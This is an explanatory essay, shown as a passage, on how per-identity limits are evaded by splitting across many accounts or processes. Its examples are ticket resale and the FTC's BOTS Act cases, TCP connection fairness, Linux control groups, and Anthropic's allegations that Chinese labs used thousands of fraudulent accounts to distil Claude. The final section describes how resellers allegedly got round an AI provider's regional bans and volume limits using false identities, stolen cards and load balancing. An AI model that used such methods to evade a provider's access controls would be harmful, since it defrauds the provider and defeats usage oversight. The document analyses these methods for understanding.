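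Some banks asked Archegos about its other positions. In 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of fraud, in a case that included evidence that Archegos had misled banks about what it held elsewhere. The large-trader number would not have solved the problem, because it covers listed shares and options but not swaps. The information also goes to the SEC, not to the banks that were deciding how much to lend.

### Price bands and trading halts

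Some market rules don't depend on who is trading. Since 2013, American exchanges have set a price band around each listed share, based on its average price over the previous five minutes. For the largest companies, the band is usually 5% either way. If the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes on every exchange.

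Market-wide halts work similarly. A 7% fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall stops it for the rest of the day.

Price limits are a kind of system-wide cap, but on prices instead of quantities. If the floor is $95, a seller with 50 accounts faces the same floor as a seller with one, so the exchange does not need to find out whether the accounts share a controller.

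An order split over time can still move the price a long way. The band follows the average price, so three falls of 4%, each spread over long enough for the average to catch up, can take a stock from $100 to about $88 without triggering a trading pause. This is mostly how the rule should work, because its purpose is to slow sudden moves and give other traders time to respond. But a band cannot replace a position limit, because a patient buyer can acquire a dangerous share of a market without the price reaching the edge of the band.

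The disadvantage of a trading halt is that it stops everyone. On the morning of 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Dealers could not value some funds while the shares they held were halted, and some investors, most of whom had done nothing to cause the halts, sold at prices far below the value of the fund's holdings.

A trading halt can also bring forward the selling it is meant to calm, because people who expect the market to close have a reason to sell first. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached both levels and closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, after four days of trading.

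## Ticket limits and resellers' accounts

Popular concerts, like the Indian share offerings, often sell out at prices well below what some people would pay, so anyone who gets extra tickets can resell them at a profit. Artists set limits so that more fans can buy tickets, according to *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The limit is often four to eight tickets per buyer.

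### How Ticketmaster counts buyers

Ticketmaster, which handles first-time sales for about 80% of major American concert venues, applies the ticket limit to each account. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) quotes Ticketmaster's purchase policy, which required each account to belong to "a unique individual" and banned using several accounts to exceed a limit.

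To catch people who used multiple accounts to get around its ticket limits, Ticketmaster compared the names, billing addresses, IP addresses and cookies linked to different purchases. From 2021 it also compared card numbers, and it sometimes texted a code to the phone number on an account. After a sale, it could look for accounts that seemed to act together and cancel their orders.

These checks aggregate accounts, since two accounts with the same card probably belong to the same buyer. But one person can have several cards, and a family may share a card and an address. Stricter matching would catch more resellers but cancel more honest orders.

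The federal Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 prohibits circumventing a technological control that a ticket seller uses online to enforce its posted limits or its rules on the order of purchase. It also prohibits selling a ticket obtained that way if the person selling it took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, but it doesn't require ticket sellers to set limits. Alston & Bird's *FTC and States Make Splash in Ticket Resale Market* (2025) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

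### The case against Key Investment Group

In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland, along with related companies and three executives. No court has yet decided whether the FTC's allegations are true.

The FTC alleges that the company obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts between November 2020 and January 2024. Many had invented names, while others belonged to friends and relatives or came from strangers who sold the company access. In the 14 months from November 2022, the company allegedly bought at least 379,776 tickets in over 107,000 purchases, for nearly $57 million. The average purchase was about 3.5 tickets, so a typical order looked like one from a family.

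The FTC also says the company took in about $64 million from reselling only some of the tickets that cost it $57 million. Subtracting one figure from the other would understate the margin, so it is better to use the 321,286 tickets for which the complaint gives both cost and resale revenue. The company allegedly paid $46.8 million for these and resold them for $52.4 million. On average, it bought a ticket for $145.53 and sold it for $163.15, a gross margin of $17.62, or 12% of the cost.

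| Alleged purchases | Limit per buyer | Accounts | Tickets | Gross margin | Margin per ticket | Margin per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,261 events other than sports | varied | not given | 321,286 | $5,661,797 | $17.62 | unknown |
| 38 Taylor Swift concerts | 6 | not given | 2,280 | $1,217,010 | $533.78 | unknown |
| Taylor Swift, 25 March 2023 | 6 | 49 | 273 | $119,227 | $436.73 | $2,433 |
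| Bruce Springsteen, 1 September 2023 | 4 | 277 | 1,530 | $20,901 | $13.66 | $75 |

For the March 2023 Swift concert, the company allegedly bought more than 45 times the per-person limit. But 49 accounts could have bought 294 tickets at six each, so every account may have stayed within the limit. Splitting can't fully explain the Springsteen purchases, because 277 accounts could have bought only 1,108 tickets at four each. Some accounts must have exceeded the limit, and the complaint doesn't explain how.

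The complaint also alleges that the company offered strangers $5 to open an account, plus $5 to $20 each time the account received a code for an early sale. An account with one code thus cost $10 to $25. By the break-even arithmetic, this was worth paying even for the Springsteen concert, and for the Swift concert the company earned about 100 times the $25 on each account. These margins are gross, before staff and other costs.

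Dividing the $5.7 million margin by 13,000 accounts gives about $436 per account. This is a rough figure because the company acquired the accounts over a longer period than the sales cover and may not have used them all. Ticket limits apply per event, so a broker can reuse an account for the next concert. According to a Ticketmaster slide in the complaint, one broker held 43,935 tickets with 83 accounts in 2018.

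### The company's defence

Key Investment Group's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that the company does not use bots and that Congress passed the BOTS Act to stop people who do. It also said that Ticketmaster had known of and approved the company's conduct since at least 2018. According to TicketNews (2025), the company says that its employees use multiple legitimate accounts, as many other resellers and even ordinary fans do.

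The company had already sued the FTC in July 2025, hoping to prevent the case. Hypebot reports that it complained the FTC was applying ticket limits to whole companies instead of individuals, which would put "nearly every Fortune 500 company" in breach of the law. That does not follow, because 50 employees who each buy two tickets for themselves are 50 separate controllers, even though they work for the same firm. If the firm decides what all 50 accounts buy and resells the tickets, there is only one controller. An employee who uses a genuine personal account to buy for the firm is a harder case, because the account does belong to a unique individual. The FTC alleges that most of the company's accounts did not belong to unique individuals.

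The company's strongest evidence that Ticketmaster approved of its using several accounts is an email from February 2024. Using a false name, the company told Ticketmaster's customer support that it had bought 61 tickets to a Bad Bunny concert through several accounts, although the limit was six, and asked to cancel them. The support agent refused a refund and suggested reselling the tickets. The agent also said the limit applied to each account, so purchases with different accounts and cards were "within the guidelines". This reading of the limit contradicts Ticketmaster's written policy, but it came from one agent, and the company wrote after learning that it was under FTC investigation.

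In April 2026 Judge George Russell refused to dismiss the FTC's case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) relies on the text of the Act, which applies to "any person" and does not mention bots. The judge also held that the Act applies regardless of how vigorously a seller enforces its limits, but he did not yet decide whether Ticketmaster had condoned the company's conduct. At this stage a judge must assume the allegations are true, so the ruling does not mean the company broke the law.

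In June the same judge dismissed the company's own lawsuit because the company can raise its constitutional arguments in the FTC's case, according to *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case* (Koenig, 2026). The FTC still listed its case as pending in August.

### The case against Ticketmaster

In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, for allegedly letting brokers exceed the limits. Ticketmaster also runs a resale marketplace. Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation and Ticketmaster sued by FTC* reports the FTC's allegation that Ticketmaster can "triple dip" on fees by charging brokers when they buy tickets and again when they resell them, then charging the fans who buy from them. Insurance Journal's *FTC Says Live Nation, Ticketmaster Joined With Ticket Brokers to Exploit Fans* (2025) puts the alleged resale fees at $3.7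 billion between 2019 and 2024.

Suppose the fees on a $100 ticket are $20. Ticketmaster gets that $20 whether the buyer is a fan or a broker. If a broker then resells the ticket on Ticketmaster's site for $200, and fees are again 20% of the price, Ticketmaster earns another $40. Its total is $60, three times what it earns when a fan buys the ticket and keeps it.

The FTC quotes an internal email in which a senior executive wrote that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy" to brokers who exceed limits. It also alleges that in 2021 Ticketmaster decided against an outside identity-verification service because it was "too effective". Ticketmaster offered brokers software called TradeDesk, which let them manage tickets from many accounts in one place. If the FTC is right, TradeDesk also showed Ticketmaster which accounts had the same controller.

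The 2018 slide shows that Ticketmaster knew by then of five brokers with a total of 6,345 accounts and 246,407 concert tickets. Key Investment Group had 3,188 of those accounts, and Ticketmaster's staff had identified it as a large-scale violator of the rule against fictitious accounts. According to the FTC, the broker was still buying tickets through thousands of such accounts four years later.

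The slide also includes the option of filtering out these brokers' concert tickets, with an estimate that this could cost about $7.7 million in sales and $959,000 in operating income. That is very little for a company of this size. But according to the slide, applying an eight-ticket limit across the board risked a "serious negative economic impact", and the FTC says that in another internal analysis, the estimated revenue loss from stopping scalpers generally was hundreds of millions of dollars. If these figures are accurate, Ticketmaster could have afforded to act against the five brokers but had much more to lose from enforcing the limits on everyone.

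### Ticketmaster's reply

Ticketmaster denies wrongdoing. In January 2026 it argued that the BOTS Act exists to help ticket sellers and applies only to resellers (Godoy, 2026, *Ticketmaster seeks to end US FTC's ticket resale case*). It formally answered the complaint in October. The company says it has spent over $1 billion fighting scalpers since 2010 and blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025 (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*).

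This figure leaves out everyone who evaded the limit, as does the number of cold-medicine sales that pharmacies refused. A seller could block millions of crude attempts by strangers while tolerating a few large brokers it knows well.

To show that brokers broke the BOTS Act, the FTC has to prove that they circumvented Ticketmaster's controls, but it also alleges that Ticketmaster knowingly let them. The FTC argues that circumventing a control means getting around it, with or without the owner's permission. If a court disagreed, evidence that Ticketmaster tolerated the brokers would weaken the BOTS Act claims in both cases.

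Both sides in the Ticketmaster case claimed that the Key Investment Group ruling helped them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company's bid*. In September 2026 the judge in Los Angeles refused to dismiss the case (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Ticketmaster must now hand over internal records, which should show the context of phrases such as "too effective". The court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

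### When the enforcer earns money from evasion

A ticket seller that earns fees on resale has less reason to make extra accounts hard to open or to look for accounts controlled by the same person. The posted limit may therefore be a poor guide to how many tickets one buyer can get. Fans and artists bear most of the harm, and they can't easily tell whether a seller that fails to enforce its limit is trying to. The best evidence is how the seller responds to evasion it has already found, which outsiders usually learn only after a lawsuit or a leak.

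About 80% of major venues use Ticketmaster, so many artists can't take their concerts elsewhere if a ticket seller is lax. If they could, competition might push sellers to be stricter.

If the seller does not enforce its limits, enforcement is left to the government, which is slower. The FTC sued REPS & Company, the broker with the most tickets on the 2018 slide, only in October 2026 (*FTC Sues Ticket Broker REPS & Company Over Illegal Ticket-Buying Tactics* (2026)). Penalties can also be small. The FTC alleged that another broker, Elite Events, exceeded the limits at more than 2,400 events in about three years. Elite settled for $300,000 (Sicurella, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026)), or less than $125 per event. By comparison, Key Investment Group's alleged gross margin averaged about $1,736 per event.

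Making the seller liable would give it a reason to enforce its limits. Live Nation objects that a seller with no limits can't break this part of the BOTS Act, so liability would encourage sellers to abandon limits. The objection is reasonable against the claims under the Act. It is weaker against the FTC's separate claim that Ticketmaster deceived customers by saying it strictly enforced limits, because a seller can avoid that charge by describing its enforcement accurately. Artists would then know what they were getting, although those who needed Ticketmaster's venues would have little power to demand better.

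Relix's *Ticketmaster Shuts Down TradeDesk Resale Platform Amid FTC Lawsuit* reports that since the FTC sued, Ticketmaster has closed TradeDesk and announced policies intended to get more tickets to fans, while saying that the FTC "presents a distorted view of the facts and the law".

Lawmakers can instead reduce the profit from reselling, which weakens the incentive for both brokers and sellers. A new law in Washington, D.C., limits resale markups to 10% (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Takes on Ticket Giants as Companies Fight Law Capping Resale Prices*). If this limit had applied to Key Investment Group's Swift tickets, which cost about $327 on average, the margin on each would have been at most $33 instead of $534. An account with six tickets would still have earned up to $196, which is more than the $25 the account might have cost but leaves far less for other expenses. In the earlier example, Ticketmaster's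 fees on the resale would have fallen from $40 to $22. Four large resale companies have sued to block the law.

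## Limits counted per network connection or per process

A computer program can open a second network connection, or start a second process (a running program that the computer tracks separately), with almost no effort and without deceiving anyone, whereas a ticket broker needs an invented name or a willing stranger for each extra account. Connections and processes therefore show what happens to per-identity limits when the identity cost *f* is close to zero.

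### How connections share a busy link

Data crosses the internet in small packets, and a router has to drop some of them when more arrive than the next link can carry. Senders set their own rates, and most software does this by following rules such as those of TCP, under which a connection gradually speeds up until it loses a packet, then halves its rate and starts speeding up again.

These rules move connections towards equal rates. Suppose two connections fill a link of 100 megabits per second (Mbps), one at 80 and the other at 20. Both lose packets and halve their rates, to 40 and 10. Both then speed up by the same amount until the link is full again, at 65 and 35. After another round they are at 57.5 and 42.5, and the gap continues to halve with each round.

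In practice the shares are only roughly equal. Floyd and Allman (2008) note in *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic* that a connection gets less if it crosses several congested routers, and that its share also depends on its round-trip time.

Suppose two neighbours share the link, and one downloads over a single connection while the other uses nine. Each of the ten connections gets about 10 Mbps, so the first neighbour has 10% of the link and the second has 90%. In general, someone with *k* connections competing against *m* others gets a share of about *k*/(*k* + *m*). A second connection would raise the first neighbour's share to 18%, and nine in total would raise it to half. If both keep adding connections, neither gains, but whoever stops first loses part of their share. Dividing a link equally among connections has the same weakness as dividing a bankrupt firm's money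 equally among named creditors, because one party can get more by counting as several.

Whether the 10–90 division counts as fair depends on what one counts. *Congestion Avoidance in Computer Networks with a Connectionless Network Layer, Part I*, an early report on the subject, says that users who share a resource should get equal amounts unless they ask for less. It measures fairness among *n* users, who receive *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, as

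(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)² / (*n*(*x*₁² + … + *x*ₙ²)).

This equals 1 when every user gets the same amount and 1/*n* when one user gets everything. The ten connections score 1, but the two neighbours score 0.61.

The neighbour with nine connections has not broken any rule. The web standard of the time recommended that browsers keep no more than two persistent connections open to any one server, but nothing enforced this. The recommendation also did not restrict a file-sharing program that downloads from 50 machines at once.

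### Briscoe's case for counting congestion

In *Flow Rate Fairness* (2007), Bob Briscoe, a network researcher at BT and University College London, argued that equal rates per connection are meaningless as a standard of fairness. He compared the idea to judging food rations by the size of each box while ignoring how many boxes each person gets. Users can take more than their neighbours by opening more connections or keeping them open longer.

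To show why time matters, Briscoe imagines a refugee camp where people queue for each loaf of bread and divide it equally. Someone who joins every queue gets far more bread than someone who joins only one, even though each loaf was divided equally. A router that divides capacity afresh at each moment has the same flaw.

Routers can't easily fix this by grouping connections, because hundreds of customers may share one internet address and one user may send from several. Treating all connections between the same two addresses as one doesn't work either. Suppose three pairs of machines carry parts of each other's transfers, so that every sender sends to every receiver. A router then counts nine pairs of addresses instead of three. If a fourth pair sends its data directly, it gets a tenth of the link, while each of the other three gets three tenths.

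In a mailing-list message quoted in Wroclawski's *why fair sharing?* (2007), Sergey Gorinsky pointed out that one application can pose as multiple flows. Gorinsky wanted fairness to apply to the people behind the traffic, but thought this would need a very different kind of network.

Briscoe's alternative is to count the congestion each user causes. Suppose two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a line that can carry 450. The line can't carry 50 of the 500 kilobits sent each second, so each user loses about 10% of what they send. Over half a second, the first user sends 100 kilobits and loses 10, while the second sends 150 and loses 15. These losses are each user's "congestion volume".

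Splitting does not change this number. If the second user sends the same data over ten connections, each loses 1.5 kilobits and the total is still 15. Congestion volume is proportional to what a user sends at a given level of congestion, so a limit or charge based on it resists splitting as well as a fixed price per unit does. Briscoe credits the underlying idea to a 1997 paper by the mathematician Frank Kelly.

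Kelly's version charged users for congestion. Briscoe thought customers would reject unpredictable bills and suggested that internet providers could keep flat monthly fees and limit the congestion each customer causes. Suppose the neighbours' link loses 1% of packets and each neighbour may cause 4 gigabytes (GB) of losses a month. The neighbour with one connection loses 45 megabytes (MB) an hour and would reach the limit in about 90 hours, while the one with nine loses 405 MB an hour and would reach it in about 10. A large backup run overnight, when the link was quiet, would use almost none of this allowance, whereas an ordinary monthly data cap would count the whole backup.

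This cap is still per identity, but each identity is a paying customer. Anyone who wants a second allowance has to buy a second subscription, which also helps fund the network.

Such a limit is hard to enforce because a provider knows who its customer is but can't see the distant links where packets may get lost. Briscoe described a possible solution called re-ECN, in which senders mark their packets with credit for the congestion they expect to cause. The network deducts from this credit as the packets meet congestion, so a sender who declares too little risks having the packets dropped. The customer's provider can add up the declared amounts across all the customer's connections. Briscoe reported that, as of mid-2007, the full specification still listed one unsolved vulnerability.

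### What the defenders replied

Floyd and Allman offered their paper as a separate view rather than a rebuttal. They defended rough equality between connections as a simple arrangement that had worked for 20 years. It requires almost nothing of routers and only simple contracts between providers, and it gives everyone a reasonable chance of some capacity. They conceded that nothing stops users from gaming it, but knew of no reports of frequent breakdowns from congestion or of "intolerable unfairness".

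They were also less troubled by heavy users, and found it acceptable that someone online for ten hours a day might get the same speed, for much the same price, as someone online for ten minutes. They doubted that most people agreed with Briscoe's principle that users should get what they pay for. Many people in the net neutrality debate wanted to protect those with less money from losing out when links were busy.

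Antonov (2007), in *why fair sharing?*, agreed with much of Briscoe's argument but objected to relying on costs alone. Providers want to maximise profit, so they also care which customers bring in the most money.

Floyd and Allman's evidence shows that the internet was usable, but not that it was fair. A neighbour who gets only 10% of a link has a slow download, and nobody reports it. The evidence also depended on most programs opening few connections, and Briscoe said this was already changing as file-sharing programs ran more connections for longer. Floyd and Allman did not really defend the connection as the right thing to count, since they listed what to count among the questions on which experts disagreed.

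They had a stronger case that it would be hard to replace. Re-ECN needed routers that marked congestion, equipment to check traffic at both ends of a connection, and new terms between providers. An individual provider would have had little to gain by going first. Briscoe's draft expired without entering the official series of internet documents.

### What internet providers count

Traffic shaping holds traffic to an agreed rate. According to *The Effect of ISP Traffic Shaping on User-Perceived Performances* (2013), engineers originally designed it for individual connections, but internet providers now apply it to all of a subscriber's traffic together. The usual method is a "token bucket", which fills with tokens at the speed the customer has paid for. Each packet uses up some tokens, and unused ones collect up to a maximum, which allows short bursts. All of the customer's connections draw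 on the same bucket, so the limit is pooled.

Shaping limits how much a customer can gain from extra connections, but may not eliminate the gain. Suppose ten customers with 20 Mbps plans share a 100 Mbps link. Nine of them are downloading over one connection each, and the tenth is downloading over nine connections.

| What the provider does | Customer with nine connections | Each of the other nine |
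|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 Mbps | 5.6 Mbps |
| Limits each customer to 20 Mbps | 20 Mbps | 8.9 Mbps |
| Divides the link equally among customers | 10 Mbps | 10 Mbps |

The arrangement in the second row works best when the shared link has enough capacity for everyone's plan, because the number of connections then doesn't affect other customers. Providers have a commercial reason to build enough capacity, since customers complain about slow service. Many applications, such as video streaming, also need only a certain rate and never try to fill a link.

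Within a household, one family member's file-sharing program can still use extra connections to take most of the capacity from another's video call, unless the home router divides capacity in some other way.

Providers have therefore accepted Briscoe's point about whom to count, though they mostly limit speed instead of congestion. They can apply limits per customer because each customer's traffic enters the network through a line that the provider manages and bills for.

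### Why a limit on each process is not enough

A similar problem arises when an operating system shares out a computer's memory. Linux can limit how much memory each process may reserve. According to the Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)*, a request that would exceed this limit fails, and a new process inherits the limits of the process that started it. But each process's memory is counted separately, so if the limit is 1 GB, a program that starts 19 more processes can reserve 20 GB in total.

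Limits on processor time have the same weakness. If each process may use 60 seconds, a program can hand its unfinished work to a new process every minute and run indefinitely.

Linux can also limit how many processes each user account runs at once. A user limited to 50 processes of 1 GB each can reserve at most 50 GB. This total is the *nc* of the break-even arithmetic, and the operating system now restricts both *n* and *c*. To hold the user to 8 GB, an administrator would have to lower the limit to 160 MB per process, and an honest user who needed one 2 GB process could no longer run it.

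The process limit has other drawbacks. It covers everything the user runs, so one faulty program that keeps starting processes can prevent the user from opening anything else. It also doesn't apply to the administrator's own processes.

### How control groups add up memory and processes

A program can get around a per-process limit by splitting its work across several processes. Linux control groups prevent this by applying one limit to the whole set of processes. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes the current version.

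Suppose an administrator creates a group called "job" that may use 8 GB of memory and run 100 processes. Inside it, the administrator creates two more groups, "download" and "analysis", with memory limits of 6 GB each. These limits add up to 12 GB, which Linux permits because the outer group's 8 GB limit still applies to their combined use.

The administrator then places one process in each inner group. Each new process starts in its parent's group, so a program can start dozens of processes without gaining any new allowance.

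When a process takes up memory, Linux charges it to that process's group and to all the groups above it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Memory Resource Controller* illustrates this with a small tree of groups, in which memory used at the bottom counts at every level up to the top. In the example, the charges might build up like this:

| Event | Download (limit 6 GB) | Analysis (limit 6 GB) | Job (limit 8 GB) |
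|---|---|---|---|
| A download process takes 3 GB | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| An analysis process takes 2 GB | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| It starts four processes, which take 0.5 GB each | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| One of the four asks for another 1.5 GB | 3 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

The last request would leave the analysis group within its own limit but put the job over 8 GB. Linux first tries to free some of the job's memory, for example by discarding copies of files that it can read from disk again. If that is not enough, it kills a process in the job, possibly a download process, even though an analysis process made the request. The administrator can instead configure Linux to kill all the processes in a group together, so that part of a program doesn't keep running without the rest.

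Linux enforces the limit on the number of processes more gently, by refusing to start another. The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* gives the example of a group limited to two processes, one of which is a shell, the program that runs typed commands. The shell can start one command at a time, but a command that needs two processes at once fails. Moving the shell to an inner group with no limit of its own makes no difference, because the outer group's limit still applies.

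This second limit is needed because a program that endlessly copies itself can use up all of a computer's process IDs before the computer runs out of memory.

An administrator can also let a user manage the inner groups. By default, the user may create any number of them, but new groups only divide up the allowance the user already has. The user can't raise the outer limit or move processes out of the area they manage. A user who manages two separate areas can't move a process from one to the other without permission over the group that contains both.

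### Why this works on one computer

The kernel, the core of the operating system, creates every process on the computer and records which process started it. It assigns each new process to a group using its own records, so a process can't fake its origin. This makes the kernel the trusted certifier that Douceur's result requires. Certification is easier here than in most systems because the kernel issues every identity itself.

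The kernel can let programs create processes freely and in almost unlimited numbers because it records which ones belong together. A bank has to infer from names and addresses whether two depositors are connected, and a router has only the addresses on packets from machines that somebody else controls.

The accounting is still imperfect, and Heo describes the tracking of memory as "not completely water-tight". If two groups use the same piece of memory, Linux charges only one of them, usually whichever used it first. When an administrator moves a process to another group, the memory it has already used stays charged to the original group. Linux can identify which group is responsible for data waiting to go to disk only on certain file systems. On others, it charges the writing to the top-level group, which has no limits. These gaps matter little for ordinary programs, but an administrator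 sharing a computer among strangers can't ignore them.

### Where the accounting ends

A record of which process started another does not show who requested the work. Suppose a program in the job group sends a large search to a database outside the group. The database's processes run the search, so the memory they use counts towards the database's group. To count that memory against the right user, the database has to keep its own record of who requested each search.

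A person can also get around the limit by using a second user account, which has its own limit of 50 processes. An administrator can limit the two accounts together by putting their processes under one outer control group, but must first know that both accounts belong to the same person.

Each computer's kernel tracks only the processes on that computer, so a program that runs on ten computers with a limit of 8 GB on each can use 80 GB. If the program contacts another computer and has a process started there, that computer's kernel records a local process as the parent, and neither computer's records link the new process to the original program. A company that owns all ten computers can add up their use by customer, but the limit then applies per account again.

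## Fraudulent accounts at AI companies

Companies that sell access to AI models track usage by customer. In 2026, Anthropic accused several Chinese AI companies of using tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its model, Claude, and of training their own models on those answers.

AI developers call this kind of training *distillation*. They routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can use the same method to copy abilities that took the original developer much longer to build. Anthropic says this breaks its terms of service.

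### What AI companies limit

Limits on a whole organisation stop a customer from gaining extra use by creating more projects. Allowances also depend on what the customer pays. Karl Kahn, the subscriber who brought the class action *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), started on Claude's Pro plan in June 2025 and later moved up to Max 5x and then Max 20x. The names of the Max plans refer to multiples of the Pro allowance. An honest heavy user can therefore buy a higher cap without opening a second account.

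Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so these customers have a cap of zero. OpenAI forbids access from inside China but is less strict about subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they serve the Singapore subsidiaries of companies including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to the Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026).

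A Chinese company that wants to distil Claude needs at least one false account to get access. Distilling it on a large scale takes many more, because each account has a volume limit, Anthropic closes the false accounts it catches, and millions of similar requests from a single account would be easy to spot.

### The February 2026 report

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's reply. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three abroad, accounted for less than 1% of the total.

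The 16 million exchanges were spread across 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. Many patterns would produce the same average. For example, 4,000 accounts could have had 3,500 exchanges each while the other 20,000 had 100 each. In that case, a cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would have stopped most of the activity while affecting only 4,000 accounts.

Use was uneven across accounts. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, those accounts averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, and the remaining accounts averaged fewer than 600. Anthropic did not give the campaigns' dates, so daily use per account is unknown. An account with 670 exchanges would have averaged nearly 100 a day over a week, but fewer than four a day over six months.

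The companies got many of their accounts from resellers, which sell access to Claude and other models in places where the providers do not. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic closed. It mixed requests meant for distillation with those of unrelated customers. Several customers could share one account, and each could spread its requests over thousands of accounts, whereas a ticket broker decides what all of its accounts buy. The reseller could also divide the cost of each identity among its customers.

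### Two rules, one set of accounts

The February accounts allegedly broke the regional ban, and some may also have helped their users exceed volume limits. A single account breaks the ban with its first request from China, but getting around a volume limit takes at least two accounts.

The count of 24,000 accounts is therefore weak evidence of how well the volume limits worked, because it includes accounts that replaced closed ones and perhaps many that never came near a limit. If Anthropic had accepted Chinese customers, a few large business accounts might have been enough for the same number of requests, although the rule against distillation would still have applied.

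The clearest sign that volume mattered comes from DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three. Anthropic thought DeepSeek's accounts were "load balancing", or sharing out requests to handle more of them, work more reliably and avoid detection.

### What the accounts had in common

In one request that Anthropic gave as typical, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data. Thousands of honest customers might send something similar. Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and were active in a coordinated pattern.

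If two unconnected accounts have a 1% chance of starting work within the same few minutes on a given day, the chance that they do so five days in a row is one in 10 billion. But a provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs to compare, so it should expect about 50 such matches by coincidence. Colleagues who all start at nine o'clock would add many more.

If the matching accounts also share a payment card and send nearly identical requests, they are probably connected. The connection may still be innocent, since an employer might pay for every account and give its staff the same template. The provider has to look at what the accounts are doing to judge whether they are breaking a rule.

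Resellers make it harder to identify who controls an account. Two accounts from the same reseller may share a payment card and an IP address even though their users have no connection to each other. A provider that attributes both accounts to one controller has identified the reseller, but not the company collecting the answers.

### Evidence and replies

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attribution of each February campaign. It relied on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

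Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check these links. Even proof that a company's staff used an account would not show what they did with the answers, since engineers at an AI company might use Claude for ordinary programming. The repetitive requests make training a more likely purpose, but they don't show which answers went into which model.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling a newer model, Claude Fable 5, on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied with a joke that the company must have trained its Kimi K3 model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1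 July and Kimi K3 had launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Those dates make it unlikely that Fable's answers made up much of K3's training, though K3 could have had a short final round of training on them. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). However, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) reports that Moonshot's requests went mostly to Opus, an older line of models, and mentions an attempt to copy Fable only in connection with another company, Zhipu.

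The agencies' advisory also has an impossible timeline. It lists models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. This error is a reason not to treat the advisory as independent confirmation of every detail, though it does not clear DeepSeek.

China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

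### What makes distillation illicit

Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's abilities without permission. The ministry objects that developers everywhere, including American ones, learn from each other's models. Several AI experts quoted by Shen rejected the word "theft" because nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

Others accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train Claude. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).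 Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime itself of distillation.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It competes with these companies, and it used the February report to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips.

These objections are strongest against the claim that training on another model's answers is wrong in itself, but they do little to excuse how the companies allegedly got the answers. Anthropic says resellers opened accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and used credentials stolen from legitimate customers. That would be fraud whatever the accounts were used for. A company that signed up under its own name and then trained on the answers would only have broken a contract.

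### Later campaigns

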